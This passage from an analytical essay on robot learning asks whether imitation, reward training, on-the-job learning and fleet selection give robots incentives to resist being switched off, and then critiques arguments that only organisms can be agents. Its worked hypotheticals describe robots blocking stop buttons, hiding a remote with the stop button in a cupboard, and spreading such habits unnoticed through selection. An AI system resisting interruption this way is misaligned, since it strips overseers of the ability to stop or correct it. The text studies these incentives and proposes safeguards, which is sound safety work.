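The distinction between imitation and reward training became less clear in April 2026, when Physical Intelligence released π0.7. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues trained the model to predict recorded actions, with almost the same objective as π0.5. But π0.7 also receives a few seconds of past observations and a more detailed instruction, which can include the next subtask, an image of how the scene should look shortly, and labels for how the recorded robot performed. The labels give the length of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that part of the recording. People supply the scores and mark the mistakes.

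π0.7's training data included attempts that the π\*0.6 specialists had made during their reward training, along with failures and clumsy demonstrations. To get good performance, the engineers ask the model for quality 5, no mistakes and an attempt shorter than about 85% of those recorded. This works much like RECAP's "positive" label, except that π0.7's training doesn't use a value function to judge each action.

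The single model matched the specialists' success rates on laundry, espresso and boxes, and had higher throughput on varied laundry and box building. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes this as distilling the experience from RECAP into one general model. Versions trained without the robots' own attempts, or without the performance labels, did worse on all four tasks, mainly because they were slower.

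The labels also made poor data useful. Ai and colleagues sorted demonstrations of T-shirt folding by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of them, and on the full set. Adding worse demonstrations kept improving performance when the models were trained with labels, but could reduce it when they were trained without them.

π0.7 can also use its skills in ways its data didn't show. It folded shirts on a pair of large industrial arms for which the company had no folding data, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms, managed 80.6%. The people who recorded the original data often gripped the cloth at a slant, whereas π0.7 gripped it from straight above, which suited the bigger arms better. In another test, it followed an instruction to put the rubbish in the dish bin and the dishes in the rubbish, the reverse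 of what its data showed. The instruction evidently controls much of what it aims for, so a person can replace that aim with another.

### Whether incentives come with the skill

π0.7 matched the specialists without being trained on a reward of its own. That doesn't tell us whether it would also copy any resistance to interruption they had learned. The published comparisons measure success and speed, and a robot that blocks its stop button may score well on both.

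The performance labels could even make the problem worse. Suppose the specialists have learned to block the button 60% of the time when someone tries to stop them, while everyone else in the data does so 5% of the time. If each group supplies half of the relevant recordings, 32.5% of them show blocking. Suppose also that blocking always lets the robot finish, and that annotators give the top score to 90% of finished attempts and 10% of stopped ones. Among recordings with the top score, the share that show blocking is then

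$$\frac{0.325\times0.9}{0.325\times0.9+0.675\times0.1}\approx81\%.$$

A model that learned these proportions would block the button 81% of the time when asked for quality 5. The specialists block it less often, even though the model's own training never rewarded it for finishing.

The same labels can help prevent this. If annotators mark 95% of the blocking as a mistake, and wrongly mark 5% of the other behaviour, then asking for quality 5 and no mistakes reduces blocking to about 19%. Giving top scores to robots that let people stop them would reduce it further. This only works if annotators know to look for blocking, which may be hard to recognise when an arm just happens to be in the way.

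A model that copies blocking as a habit may not look for new ways to stay on. A specialist that keeps practising could find them by accident, and its training would reinforce them. But π0.7 adapted its grip to a robot with a different body, so it might also adapt an inherited habit to robots that never practised it. It could also have learned the specialists' aim of finishing the job, and might then resist being switched off in ways none of them had shown. Engineers could test the specialists and the general model in the same way, with an off button, a chime button and a wall switch. If only the specialists interfered with an unfamiliar switch, that would suggest the general model had copied their movements but not their aim.

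The table applies the four incentive conditions to the three ways of training.

| Incentive condition | Copying people, as in π0.5 | Reward training, as in π\*0.6 | Copying reward-trained robots, as in π0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences select behaviour | Only through the choice of recordings, unless the policy has inferred people's goals | Yes, through labels for success and speed | Indirectly, through the specialists' training and the performance labels |
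| Switch-off lowers the score | No, unless engineers remove recordings that end in a stop | Yes, if a stop counts as a failure | In effect, if the specialists lost reward for stops or annotators mark stopped attempts down |
| The horizon reaches past the switch-off | No horizon in the training objective, though an inferred goal could have one | Yes, but only to the end of the attempt | No horizon in its own objective, but copied behaviour can reflect the specialists' horizon |
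| The robot can influence the switch and has learned this or can foresee it | Only if recordings show how, or the policy can work it out | Only if practice includes occasions when its actions prevented a stop | Possibly without any practice of its own, if the specialists had learned how |

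## Robots that keep learning while they work

RECAP's robots practised in rounds, and engineers retrained the model after each round. Other robots keep learning while they work. If learning needs a motive, these robots would have that motive at work too. Such a robot could also acquire a reason to stop people from switching it off when it is already in a customer's building, long after its developer finished testing it.

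### What changes, when, and who approves it

Robots that learn from their work follow four main designs.

| Design | What changes | When | Who lets the change into use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch retraining | The main model's weights | Between rounds of data collection | The developer |
| Online reinforcement learning | A small network beside a frozen model | During practice, often after each attempt | Nobody checks each update, but people set the task and the limits |
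| Growing store of experience | Notes, programs or past attempts, while the weights stay fixed | Between attempts | Usually the system itself |
| Pooled learning | One set of weights shared by a fleet | Continuously, as robots send in finished attempts | The training system, using success labels from people |

Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 and π0.7 are examples of batch retraining. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) and *RoboDoctor* (2026) describe systems that use a growing store. The first system saves its programs, results and failure analyses for later tasks, and the second reads a record of earlier attempts before it plans the next. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) concludes that no robot yet runs the whole cycle of acting and improving without a human.

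Reimagine Robotics, founded by former leaders of Google DeepMind's applied robotics team, lets workers show a robot a task, watch it try and correct it. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* reports that the company's robots tend 3D printers overnight at a plastics firm, and that three of them help to take apart used hard drives. These claims come from a media release, and Evertiq gives no success rates. It also isn't clear whether "learning on the job" means that a worker's correction changes the robot's weights or adds a stored example. This matters because a stored example is easy to delete, whereas a change to the weights can affect how the robot does other tasks.

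### Practice on the hardest few seconds

Plugging in a cable is easy until the last few millimetres. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, left the easy part to a large vision-language-action model with frozen weights and trained two small networks for the rest. An added component compresses the large model's internal state into a short list of numbers, the RL token. From this, a "critic" network estimates how much reward will follow a movement, and an "actor" network edits the movements that the large model proposes. The actor learns to minimise

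$$-Q(x,a)+\beta\,\|a-\tilde a\|^2,$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate in situation $x$, $\tilde a$ the proposed movement, $a$ the edited one, and $\beta$ the price of departing from the proposal. Removing the second term hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method.

During training, an operator decides when to hand control to the small networks and labels each attempt a success, worth 1, or a failure, worth 0. Training took 400 to 1,000 attempts, depending on the task, and raised the success rate at the critical stage of driving in a tiny screw from 20% to 65%. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the median time for an Ethernet plug fell from 228 steps to 66, or from 4.6 seconds to 1.3 at 50 steps a second. The median for people steering the robot was 146 steps. The robot had learned to press on the plug and wiggle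 it, which nobody had demonstrated. All these results are the company's own.

The labels say nothing about speed, but the objective does:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 per step, for instance, success after 228 steps is worth 0.10 and success after 66 steps is worth 0.52. The sum stops at $T$, the end of the attempt, so a robot that someone switches off loses at most one point. The stages that Xu and colleagues trained usually last 5 to 20 seconds, and the reward covers nothing after that.

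The same approach can work for longer jobs. If four stages of a five-stage job each succeed 95% of the time and the other succeeds 50% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 41% of the time. Raising the weak stage to 90% brings the total to about 73%. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PARTS that practises only the weak stages. People identify these stages and write a "contract" for each, which sets where the stage starts, which movements the robot may change and what counts as success. AI coding agents turn the contracts into programs that start the practice, check the result and control whether the robot retries. PARTS raised success on complete jobs from 32% to 61% on a two-armed robot and from 50% to 95% on a single arm.

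Sometimes a robot fails at one stage of a task because of how it finished the one before. It may pick up an earbud but hold it at an angle that makes insertion difficult. Su and colleagues therefore count a preparatory stage as a success only if it leaves everything ready for what follows. For example, an earbud case must be open and held the right way round. The network that prepares the case gets no reward for the later insertion, but it learns to make insertion easier because people included what insertion requires in its definition of success. The network therefore did not need a longer time horizon.

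### A robot that looks for what it cannot do

PARTS relies on people to find a robot's weaknesses. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, gave this job to a program. Their system, FIND, works at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a stand for the mug. Its eight tasks form pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing the drawer, so people rarely have to tidy up between attempts. The robot repeats this cycle:

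1. A vision-language model looks at the table and works out which of the eight tasks are possible.
2. A program picks one of them at random, favouring those the robot has recently failed.
3. The robot tries it. A frozen π0.5 model proposes movements, and a small network corrects them when its critic predicts a sufficient benefit.
4. The vision-language model compares images from before and after the attempt and records a success or a failure.
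5. The small network learns from the result, and the next attempt starts with the table as it now is.

A task's chance of selection is proportional to its weight,

$$w_i=\max(\epsilon,\,1-\hat p_i),$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts and $\epsilon$ keeps even mastered tasks in rotation. If two tasks are possible and the robot succeeds at them 90% and 40% of the time, their weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so it practises the harder one 86% of the time.

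Over five runs, the average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. One six-hour run included 456 attempts, and a person had to step in 30 times, mostly because a dropped object had landed awkwardly. Without the preference for weak tasks, the robot improved much more slowly.

Of the systems in this section, FIND comes closest to having a persistent goal. Nobody tells the robot what to do next. It chooses tasks based on its record of failures, so the aim of improving at its weakest tasks continues from one task to the next. This aim has a weakness similar to the noisy-television problem, because a task the robot could never do would keep the highest weight forever. Fang and colleagues avoid this by using a fixed list of tasks that the original model sometimes completes.

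This persistent goal doesn't give the robot a reason to stay on. It is a formula outside the policy that compares past success rates and doesn't predict what will happen if someone switches the robot off. The small network learns from consequences, but its reward depends only on the current attempt, not on improvement over the afternoon. That would change if engineers trained the task chooser itself to maximise improvement over a month. The chooser would then meet the first three incentive conditions, because a robot that is off doesn't improve. It would meet the fourth if it learned that some tasks keep people away from the switch.

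### Ninety-six robots and one policy

A single robot gathers experience slowly. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) presents Collective Experience Learning, in which one policy learns from the experience of up to 96 robots. The policy first learns from human demonstrations and corrections. After that, it learns to copy the robots' own successful attempts, and operators only reset the scene and label each attempt a success or a failure.

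Failures determine which successful attempts are used most in training. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt. It searches the shared collection for the successful attempts, typically ten, that contain the most similar moments. Training then uses those parts of the recordings more often, and the updated policy goes back to the robots. For example, if one robot fumbles while putting a phone into its box, training makes more use of recordings in which other robots got out of a similar position.

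The researchers tested the final policies on two robots that had not collected any training data, with 120 trials for each of five tasks. Success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. Training with 96 robots raised the success rate for packaging a phone from 79.2% to 98.3%. Larger fleets generally did better, but they also had more data, because each robot collected data for the same length of time. The comparison therefore shows the value of more experience, whichever robots it comes from.

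A robot that is switched off for good can't learn from the event, because it records nothing afterwards and never acts again. But if it belongs to a fleet that pools its data, the record of its interrupted attempt can remain, and the other robots can learn from it.

Searching for similar moments could make this worse. Suppose the collection holds 10,000 successful attempts, and in ten of them a person reached for the stop button but the robot's arm happened to be in the way. With ordinary sampling, those ten make up 0.1% of the training data. If an operator then stops another robot and labels the attempt a failure, the seconds before the stop show a hand near the button, so the search may pick out those ten recordings and make the policy copy them more often. All the robots would then learn to block the button. Counting a wanted stop as a success also prevents this.

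### One attempt or an unending stream

The systems described so far all score one attempt at a time. Reinforcement learning can also treat a robot's whole working life as a single stream and maximise the average reward per step:

$$\bar r(\pi)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\Big].$$

The delivery robot shows how much this changes. As before, it has a 1% chance of being permanently switched off before each delivery. The table gives total deliveries, minus any penalties, for the first two objectives, and the average per delivery slot for the unending stream.

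| What counts | Switch left alone | Switch disabled | Disabled, with one penalty of 40 | Disabled, with a charge of 2 per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One delivery | 0.99 | 1 | −39 | −1 |
| 100 deliveries | 62.8 | 100 | 60 | −100 |
| Average over an unending stream | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the robot leaves the switch alone, someone will eventually turn the robot off, and the endless zeros that follow bring its average down to 0. A single penalty of any size also averages out to 0 over an unending stream. The penalty of 40 that protected the switch over 100 deliveries therefore has no effect, and engineers would need a penalty that recurs for as long as the switch stays disabled.

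The effect of switching the robot off overnight, by contrast, depends on which hours the engineers count when they calculate its average reward. The night doesn't lower the average if they count only the hours when the robot is on, but if they count all 24, eight hours off makes the average a third lower than it could be if the robot worked all day and night.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI systems should learn from long streams of their own experience, lasting months or years, because short, separate exchanges end before the later results of an action appear. A health assistant, for example, could follow a person's sleep and exercise for months and find out which advice had worked. They also argued that data from people can't take a system beyond what people already know. They accepted that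 such systems would give people fewer chances to step in, but thought that a system that keeps adapting could notice when it was upsetting people and change its behaviour.

Sutton's team has since helped set up a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing. Global Times' *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training* (2026) describes how robots there learn through touch and collisions. If one walks into a wall, it records what happened and adjusts its next attempt. Kris De Asis, a researcher at the Openmind Research Institute, told the newspaper that learning this way is slower than imitation and that robots must be sturdy enough to survive their mistakes.

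Learning over a long period may not require any change to the weights. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attributes this view to people optimistic about current methods. New employees are often said to need six months before they are useful. If a model could keep six months of work in its context, the material it can consult while running, it might learn the job that way. *VLRLA* (2026) reports a small step in this direction, a robot model that improves during use by consulting its past actions and rewards.

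Patel himself doubts that this will be enough. He argues that a context growing with every day of work doesn't scale, whereas people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere. He also thinks it wasteful for a model to lose what it learns in use, since only real work reveals which mistakes it tends to make. Robots add a practical difficulty, because video fills a context much faster than text.

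The robot results so far don't settle which side is right, because the tasks last seconds or minutes. Like RECAP's results, they show large gains without any reward that depends on what happens after the current attempt. Silver and Sutton's argument applies more to jobs whose results arrive late, such as keeping a garden healthy. Learning through context instead of new weights wouldn't guarantee short-lived goals, because a context that holds six months of work can also hold a goal for six months.

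### How a short-sighted learner can shape its own future

Scoring each attempt separately can fail to keep a robot's horizon short, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift means that a learner's own behaviour changes the data it meets later. FIND's robot causes such a shift with every attempt, because the way it leaves the table determines which tasks are possible next. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and "revealed" if the learner would learn to act on it.

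Their simplest example is a program that has to guess two numbers in every round. Both numbers vary at random around zero, so the best guess for each is 0. The program's loss is its squared error, which averages the square of the guess plus the number's variance. There is also a loophole: if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. With a variance of 1 for each number, the average losses are:

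| Guess for the second number | Loss in the first round | Loss in every later round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Just above 0.5 | 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 | 0 + 1.25 = 1.25 |

The higher guess raises the error by 0.25 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. Ordinary training adjusts the program to reduce its current error, so it moves the guess back towards 0 and the incentive to guess higher stays hidden.

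Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of the program side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then varies settings such as the learning rate. A copy whose second guess happens to be above 0.5 has a lower loss, so the outer loop is more likely to copy it. With large populations, the programs often exploited the loophole, although each one still learned only from its current error.

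In the second test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

A learner that cares only about the current round should always defect and will average −0.5, whereas one that always cooperates averages 0. Learners trained with REINFORCE, a standard method, and no outer loop defected as intended. Learners trained with population-based training often cooperated, especially when the population was large and copying was frequent.

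Even copying after every round had this effect, so a longer evaluation period can't fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it receives the benefit in the same round that the outer loop scores it. Q-learning made a similar mistake without an outer loop. Its discount factor was zero, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly received a reward of −0.5 when it defected and 0 when it cooperated.

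A developer could create the same kind of outer loop with household robots. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 homes, each robot runs its own version of a policy, and every week the developer copies the 20 versions that finished the most chores over the 20 that finished the fewest. Five versions habitually put the remote control with the stop button in a closed cupboard, so people interrupt them less and they always rank near the top. The habit spreads from 5 homes to 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and then 100 in six weeks. No version earned a reward for avoiding interruptions, and the developer may never have noticed the habit.

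Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a robot hid the remote, the benefit would then go to the version that worked in that home next, so the robot would not raise its own ranking. In their two tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It was less effective with small populations and very short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

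Context swapping didn't work in a more complicated simulation, in which a program recommended news articles and the articles changed readers' interests. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate, but also made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in programs that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak learner may pass a test that a better version would fail. These are all toy settings, and a robot would need many more steps to turn a hidden remote into extra chores. But the results show that setting a learner's own discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

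### What sets the horizon

Selection across updates can extend the horizon to the whole period over which the developer compares versions, as it did with the weekly ranking. The value estimate can extend it too. PARTS trains its critic towards the target

$$y=\sum_{\tau=0}^{C-1}\gamma^\tau r_\tau+(1-d)\,\gamma^C\,Q(s',U'),$$

where $C$ is the number of steps in a run of movements and $Q(s',U')$ the value expected after it (PARTS takes the lower of two estimates). The marker $d$ is 1 at the end of an attempt and 0 otherwise, so value from the next attempt never enters the sum. The critic can keep its weights from one attempt to the next without looking any further ahead. But if an engineer left out the marker, perhaps because the robot never stops between attempts, each success would also include the value of later ones. With a discount of 0.9 from one attempt to the next, a robot that always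 succeeds would expect $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ points instead of 1, and would lose ten times as much by being switched off.

Letting a robot choose what to practice, as in FIND, extends the horizon only if training or selection also shapes how it chooses, for example by keeping the versions of the robot that improve most over a week.

RECAP begins each round of training from the same pre-trained model to avoid drift, so a habit in one version's weights doesn't pass directly to the next. The habit can still return through earlier recordings in the training data, so starting fresh protects the switch only if someone also checks that data.

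Checking updates before use can also improve performance. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) reports that a system that verified its updates gained 9.0 percentage points over a frozen policy on ten simulated tasks, while updating on a fixed schedule without verification gained only 1.0. But a check that keeps whichever version scores highest is itself an outer selection loop, even when a person does the checking. Human approval shortens the horizon only if the approver also looks at how the robot got its score and rejects, for example, a version that finishes more chores because people can no longer find the remote.

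## The argument that only living things can cope with open environments

Robots that learn by copying, by reward or on the job all depend on people to decide what counts as success. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that this dependence limits what any such robot can do. In their view, only organisms can find new uses for the things around them, because only organisms need anything. If they are right, premise 1 is true, and no amount of data will produce a machine that copes with an unfamiliar yard the way a rat does.

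### Coconuts and an engine block

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. A step affords climbing, for instance, and a locked door is an obstacle. Roli and colleagues reason about affordances roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another. An engine block can be part of a car, a paperweight, a wine rack or something to crack coconuts on. Knowing that it makes a good paperweight doesn't tell you that its corners will open a coconut.
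2. An organism can pick out the uses that matter, because it has to keep itself alive and so some things are good or bad for it.
3. An algorithm works within a set of possibilities that its designers fixed, explicitly or implicitly, and nothing matters to it.
4. A machine that runs on an algorithm therefore can't find new uses as organisms do, even if it has a body.

They compare an algorithm's possibilities to Lego bricks. You can build an unlimited number of things from them, but only by joining them in the ways their shape allows. With sticky tape and a cutter, you can join bricks anywhere and cut them into any shape, so nobody can list every possible part.

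Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block to do it with. A planning program could work out how if somebody told it that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. But then, they argue, the program hasn't discovered anything. A robot moving at random might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it would have no reason to think this more useful than the fact that the block can move to the left. If the solution takes several such discoveries, the robot may get no sign of progress until the coconut opens.

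The argument is most persuasive for situations that nobody foresaw. An instruction covers only what the person giving it thought of, whereas an animal has its needs in every situation. Rising water in a rat's tunnel matters to the rat even if the rat has never experienced a flood.

### Mimicry and agency

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, proposes "algorithmic mimicry" as a better name for AI, because he thinks programs can imitate agents without being agents. He gives three reasons:

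- Organisms make and maintain themselves, so they have goals of their own. People give an algorithm its goals and the computer it runs on.
- A cell's "software" and "hardware" produce each other, since genes code for the enzymes that read genes. A robot's program doesn't build its arms.
- Organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined. An algorithm works in a "small world", where somebody has already put every problem into a definite form.

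An organism must keep working to stay alive, and Jaeger thinks this is why anything matters to it. By contrast, engineers can store a program, erase it and reload it without making it work any worse. Jaeger accepts that a computer can simulate self-production to some extent, but he doesn't expect the simulation to capture everything a living thing can do. He predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

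*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) instead bases agency on a property of computation called computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can find out what a process will do without going through all its steps. Jaeger's paper already contains the objection that such a program may surprise us but its rules stay the same, whereas an organism keeps rebuilding the constraints that govern its behaviour.

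The definition of agency by Barandiaran and colleagues supports part of Jaeger's case. Its three conditions are individuality, asymmetry and norms of one's own. To explain asymmetry, which means being a source of changes in the interaction, they compare somebody who falls off a cliff with somebody who dives off it. The two bodies move through the air in almost the same way, but only the diver is acting. They write this as

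$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q,$$

where $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ the state of its environment, and $Q$ the conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat both sides alike. The third adds that, for some period $T$, the system itself changes one of those conditions, $p$, as the diver does by jumping.

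A kitchen robot does something similar when it shuts a drawer, but it fails the other two conditions. To count as an individual, a system must be a network of processes that keep one another going and would each run down if isolated. A robot's gripper doesn't decay when somebody unscrews it from the arm. The robot also fails the condition on norms, because its norms come from the people who trained and instructed it.

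So the robot isn't an agent in the thick sense, but we can't infer from this how well it can cope with a new kitchen. The three conditions don't include finding new uses for objects, and a bacterium swimming towards food meets all three but can't clear a table. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for agents that aren't alive. They also accept that a norm can start outside an individual, as social norms do, if the individual internalises it and is affected by success or failure. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still starts from self-maintenance, tracing agency from protocells, simple self-sustaining precursors of cells, up to human autonomy.

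### Whether a learned network is a fixed set

Step 3 seems to fit older programs, in which engineers wrote down every category, better than neural networks, which learn their own. Roli and colleagues reply that a network can only find correlations among variables that people defined when they chose its data, and that its designers also choose how to measure improvement. Jaeger adds that the correlations were in the data all along, even if no person could have seen them.

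It helps to ask how restrictive such a set is for a real robot. Ai and colleagues feed π0.7 camera images that are 448 pixels wide and 448 high. With three colours per pixel and 256 levels of each, the number of possible images is

$$256^{\,448\times448\times3}\approx10^{1{,}450{,}000}.$$

This set is fixed, but it includes pictures of every engine block and every oddly cut piece of Lego that could appear in front of the camera. Similarly, if the arms are strong enough, the movements they can make already include swinging a coconut against a sharp corner. Animals also have a limited number of muscles and light-sensitive cells.

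Step 3 is therefore a problem on either definition of the fixed set. If the set contains everything the robot could see or do, it already contains the new uses, so working within it is no handicap. If it contains only the categories that designers named, a learned network can go beyond it. Roli and colleagues are committed to the broader set because they count whatever a network learns as implicitly given.

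They support the claim with Avida, a simulation in which digital "organisms" evolve. These organisms can exploit a new source of food only because the programmers defined it as possible food when they set up the simulation. But things in a simulation have only the properties that follow from its program, whereas a real engine block has sharp corners whether or not any programmer thought of them. Roli and colleagues grant that a robot could come across those corners, but they argue that it has no way to tell that the corners matter. Step 3 therefore depends on step 2.

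The conclusion also goes further than one of their own comparisons allows. They liken their argument to Kurt Gödel's proof about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, and say that some behaviour of organisms will always fall outside any existing formal model. They concede that engineers can then extend the model to include it, though the process never ends. Writing $M$ for a model and $b$ for a behaviour, there are two different claims here:

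$$\forall M\,\exists b:\ M \text{ lacks } b \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists b\,\forall M:\ M \text{ lacks } b.$$

The first claim is that every model leaves something out. It doesn't follow that there is one particular thing every model leaves out, which is the second claim. An animal's skills at any moment also leave something out. To show that machines can't match animals, Roli and colleagues need the second claim, or at least evidence that animals extend their skills in a way no learning machine can. They also remark that the exceptions Gödel found in number theory are extremely rare in practice. Exceptions might be rare in housework too.

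### Where relevance can come from

The argument then depends on whether relevance has to come from a system's own survival. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains that Gibson thought an object's meaning may change with an observer's needs, but its affordances don't depend on what the observer needs at the moment. A step is climbable even for somebody with no reason to climb it. Later writers in the enactive tradition, which grounds thinking in a body's interactions with the world, hold however that a perceiver must evaluate things in relation to its own interests.

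Need can explain why an animal wants the coconut open, but not how it finds out that a sharp corner will help. A hungry chimpanzee faces the same search as the robot. Suppose opening the coconut takes five steps, with 100 options at each. The table gives the chance of getting all five right in one attempt.

| How the animal or robot chooses | Chance of the right option per step | Chance of all five |
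|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| With a rough sense of what usually helps | 30% | 1 in 412 |
| With somebody naming each step | 90% | 59% |

Hunger may keep an animal trying for longer, but a few thousand extra attempts make little difference in the first row. The animal needs some knowledge of what tends to work. Such knowledge can come from evolution, experience or recordings of people. Roli and colleagues point to Caledonian crows, which solve puzzles that take several improvised steps. They attribute this ability to "semiosis", the making of meaning, but don't describe how it narrows the search.

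Instructions can also make things relevant. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 with commands such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup". It followed them better than the company's earlier models, and better still when a second network generated pictures of what the scene should look like next. The command made the spoon relevant, and the link between spoons and soup came from data that people had produced. Jaeger would answer that the robot is acting on somebody else's behalf. That is true, but whose goal the robot serves is a separate question from how skilfully it acts.

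A household robot's own survival could even be a poor guide to what it should notice. Carbon monoxide doesn't harm a machine, so a robot that noticed only what affected its own upkeep would ignore a leak that could kill the family. A robot that had learned from people what is dangerous to them would be more likely to raise the alarm.

Roboticists often use "affordance" without referring to need. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) treats a full model of affordances as a kind of world model, which a machine has to learn for itself because what it can do depends on its own body. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a self-driving car as perceiving affordances such as stopping for pedestrians. Roli and colleagues define affordances by an agent's own goals, and neither use refutes them. But a car that reliably predicts what its brakes will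 do can stop in time whichever definition is used.

### A sweet potato and an air fryer

Physical Intelligence has tried π0.7 on a task closer to the disputed case, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Ai and colleagues had collected no demonstrations of this task. When they searched the training data afterwards, they found two episodes of a robot pushing in or moving an air fryer's basket in a home, and some recordings of a different robot arm in a public collection. They think general knowledge from the web probably helped too.

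The engineers first gave the robot only the instruction. Then a person talked it through the job step by step. After several rounds of this coaching, the engineers used the spoken instructions to train a high-level policy that selects the next step based on the scene, the overall task and the earlier steps. The robot then did the job without a coach, and nobody had steered its arms by remote control to teach it.

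| Stage | Result | What a defender of the argument can claim | What a robot builder can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | Part of the job, after a few false starts | The robot couldn't work out the rest by itself | It did part of a job that nobody had demonstrated |
| Coaching | Much better | A person decided what mattered at every step | It already had the movements and mainly lacked the right order |
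| High-level policy trained on the coaching | Much better than the first attempt, with no coach | The engineers extended the model by one task, as Roli and colleagues say they always can | It learned what mattered from words, without needing anything itself |

The third row fits the builder's view better. Coaching improved the robot's performance without giving it any more stake in its own survival, so it had lacked information about the task. The first row fits the view of Roli and colleagues better, because an adult who had never seen an air fryer would probably manage without a coach. π0.7 also failed to make toast from a single command. But an adult has both decades of experience in kitchens and a body to keep alive, and the trial can't separate their effects.

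It also isn't a pure test of finding new uses, because an air fryer is meant for cooking things like potatoes, and a designer gave it a handle and a basket to make that easy. Ai and colleagues say their training data are so broad that they find it hard to measure how new an instruction is, so no one can be sure how new this job was.

A stricter test would give the robot a task and no purpose-made tool. For example, it could be told only to get a ring out of a narrow jar, and be given a few oddly shaped objects newly made for the test. Experimenters would record which objects it tried and whether it moved on sensibly after a failure. To find out whether having to survive helps, they would also need a second robot with the same body and training that had to keep itself running. If the second robot found more uses for the objects than the first, and not just because it tried for longer, that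 would be evidence for step 2.

Roli and colleagues admit that if no test could tell a good imitation from true agency, their argument might have no practical importance. They answer that their account explains more, since it also covers how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt it, but a good imitation would still be enough for someone who only wants a machine to clean the kitchen.

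### If the argument is right

On this view, a machine that doesn't maintain itself lacks both an animal's full competence and any ends of its own. Premise 1 would be true, but line 3 of the worry would fail, because the useful robots that firms now build would never become competent enough for it to apply. Jaeger therefore considers it extremely unlikely that a general AI with aims of its own will escape human control, and would rather people worried about the harm that narrow AI does to human behaviour.

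The four incentive conditions are less reassuring, because none of them requires a system to have goals of its own. A shirt-folding robot whose training counts every stop as a failure could learn to block its stop button, even though people supplied its goal, data and reward. It wouldn't need to invent a new use for anything, since moving an arm in front of a button is well within its fixed set of actions. Limited competence makes some kinds of resistance less likely, such as improvising a way round an unfamiliar safeguard, but it doesn't make simple kinds less likely.

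If only self-maintaining systems can be fully competent, a firm that wanted an animal's competence would have to build such a system. Roli and colleagues mention robots made from living cells as a possible route, and say they are both curious and apprehensive about it. They write that a system that chose its own goals would "by definition" not be aligned with human interests, and that people might be unable to control it. The first claim goes too far, because a dog has its own goals and many of them suit its owner. Even so, a self-maintaining machine would have a stake in staying intact from the start, whatever job people gave it.

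## Machines built to look after their own needs

No robot grows its own parts, but some have been able to recharge themselves since the late 1940s. Builders can make a machine recharge itself with a fixed routine, a reward for meeting its needs, or a planner designed to minimize a penalty. Only some of these methods give the machine a reason to stay switched on.

### Going back to the charger

The neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots, which he called tortoises, in Bristol in 1948 and 1949. They drove towards moderate light and away from very bright light. Walter put a bright lamp in the hutch that held the charger, so a tortoise with a full battery kept away. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive to light. The tortoise then responded to the lamp as it did to moderate light, and drove into the hutch.

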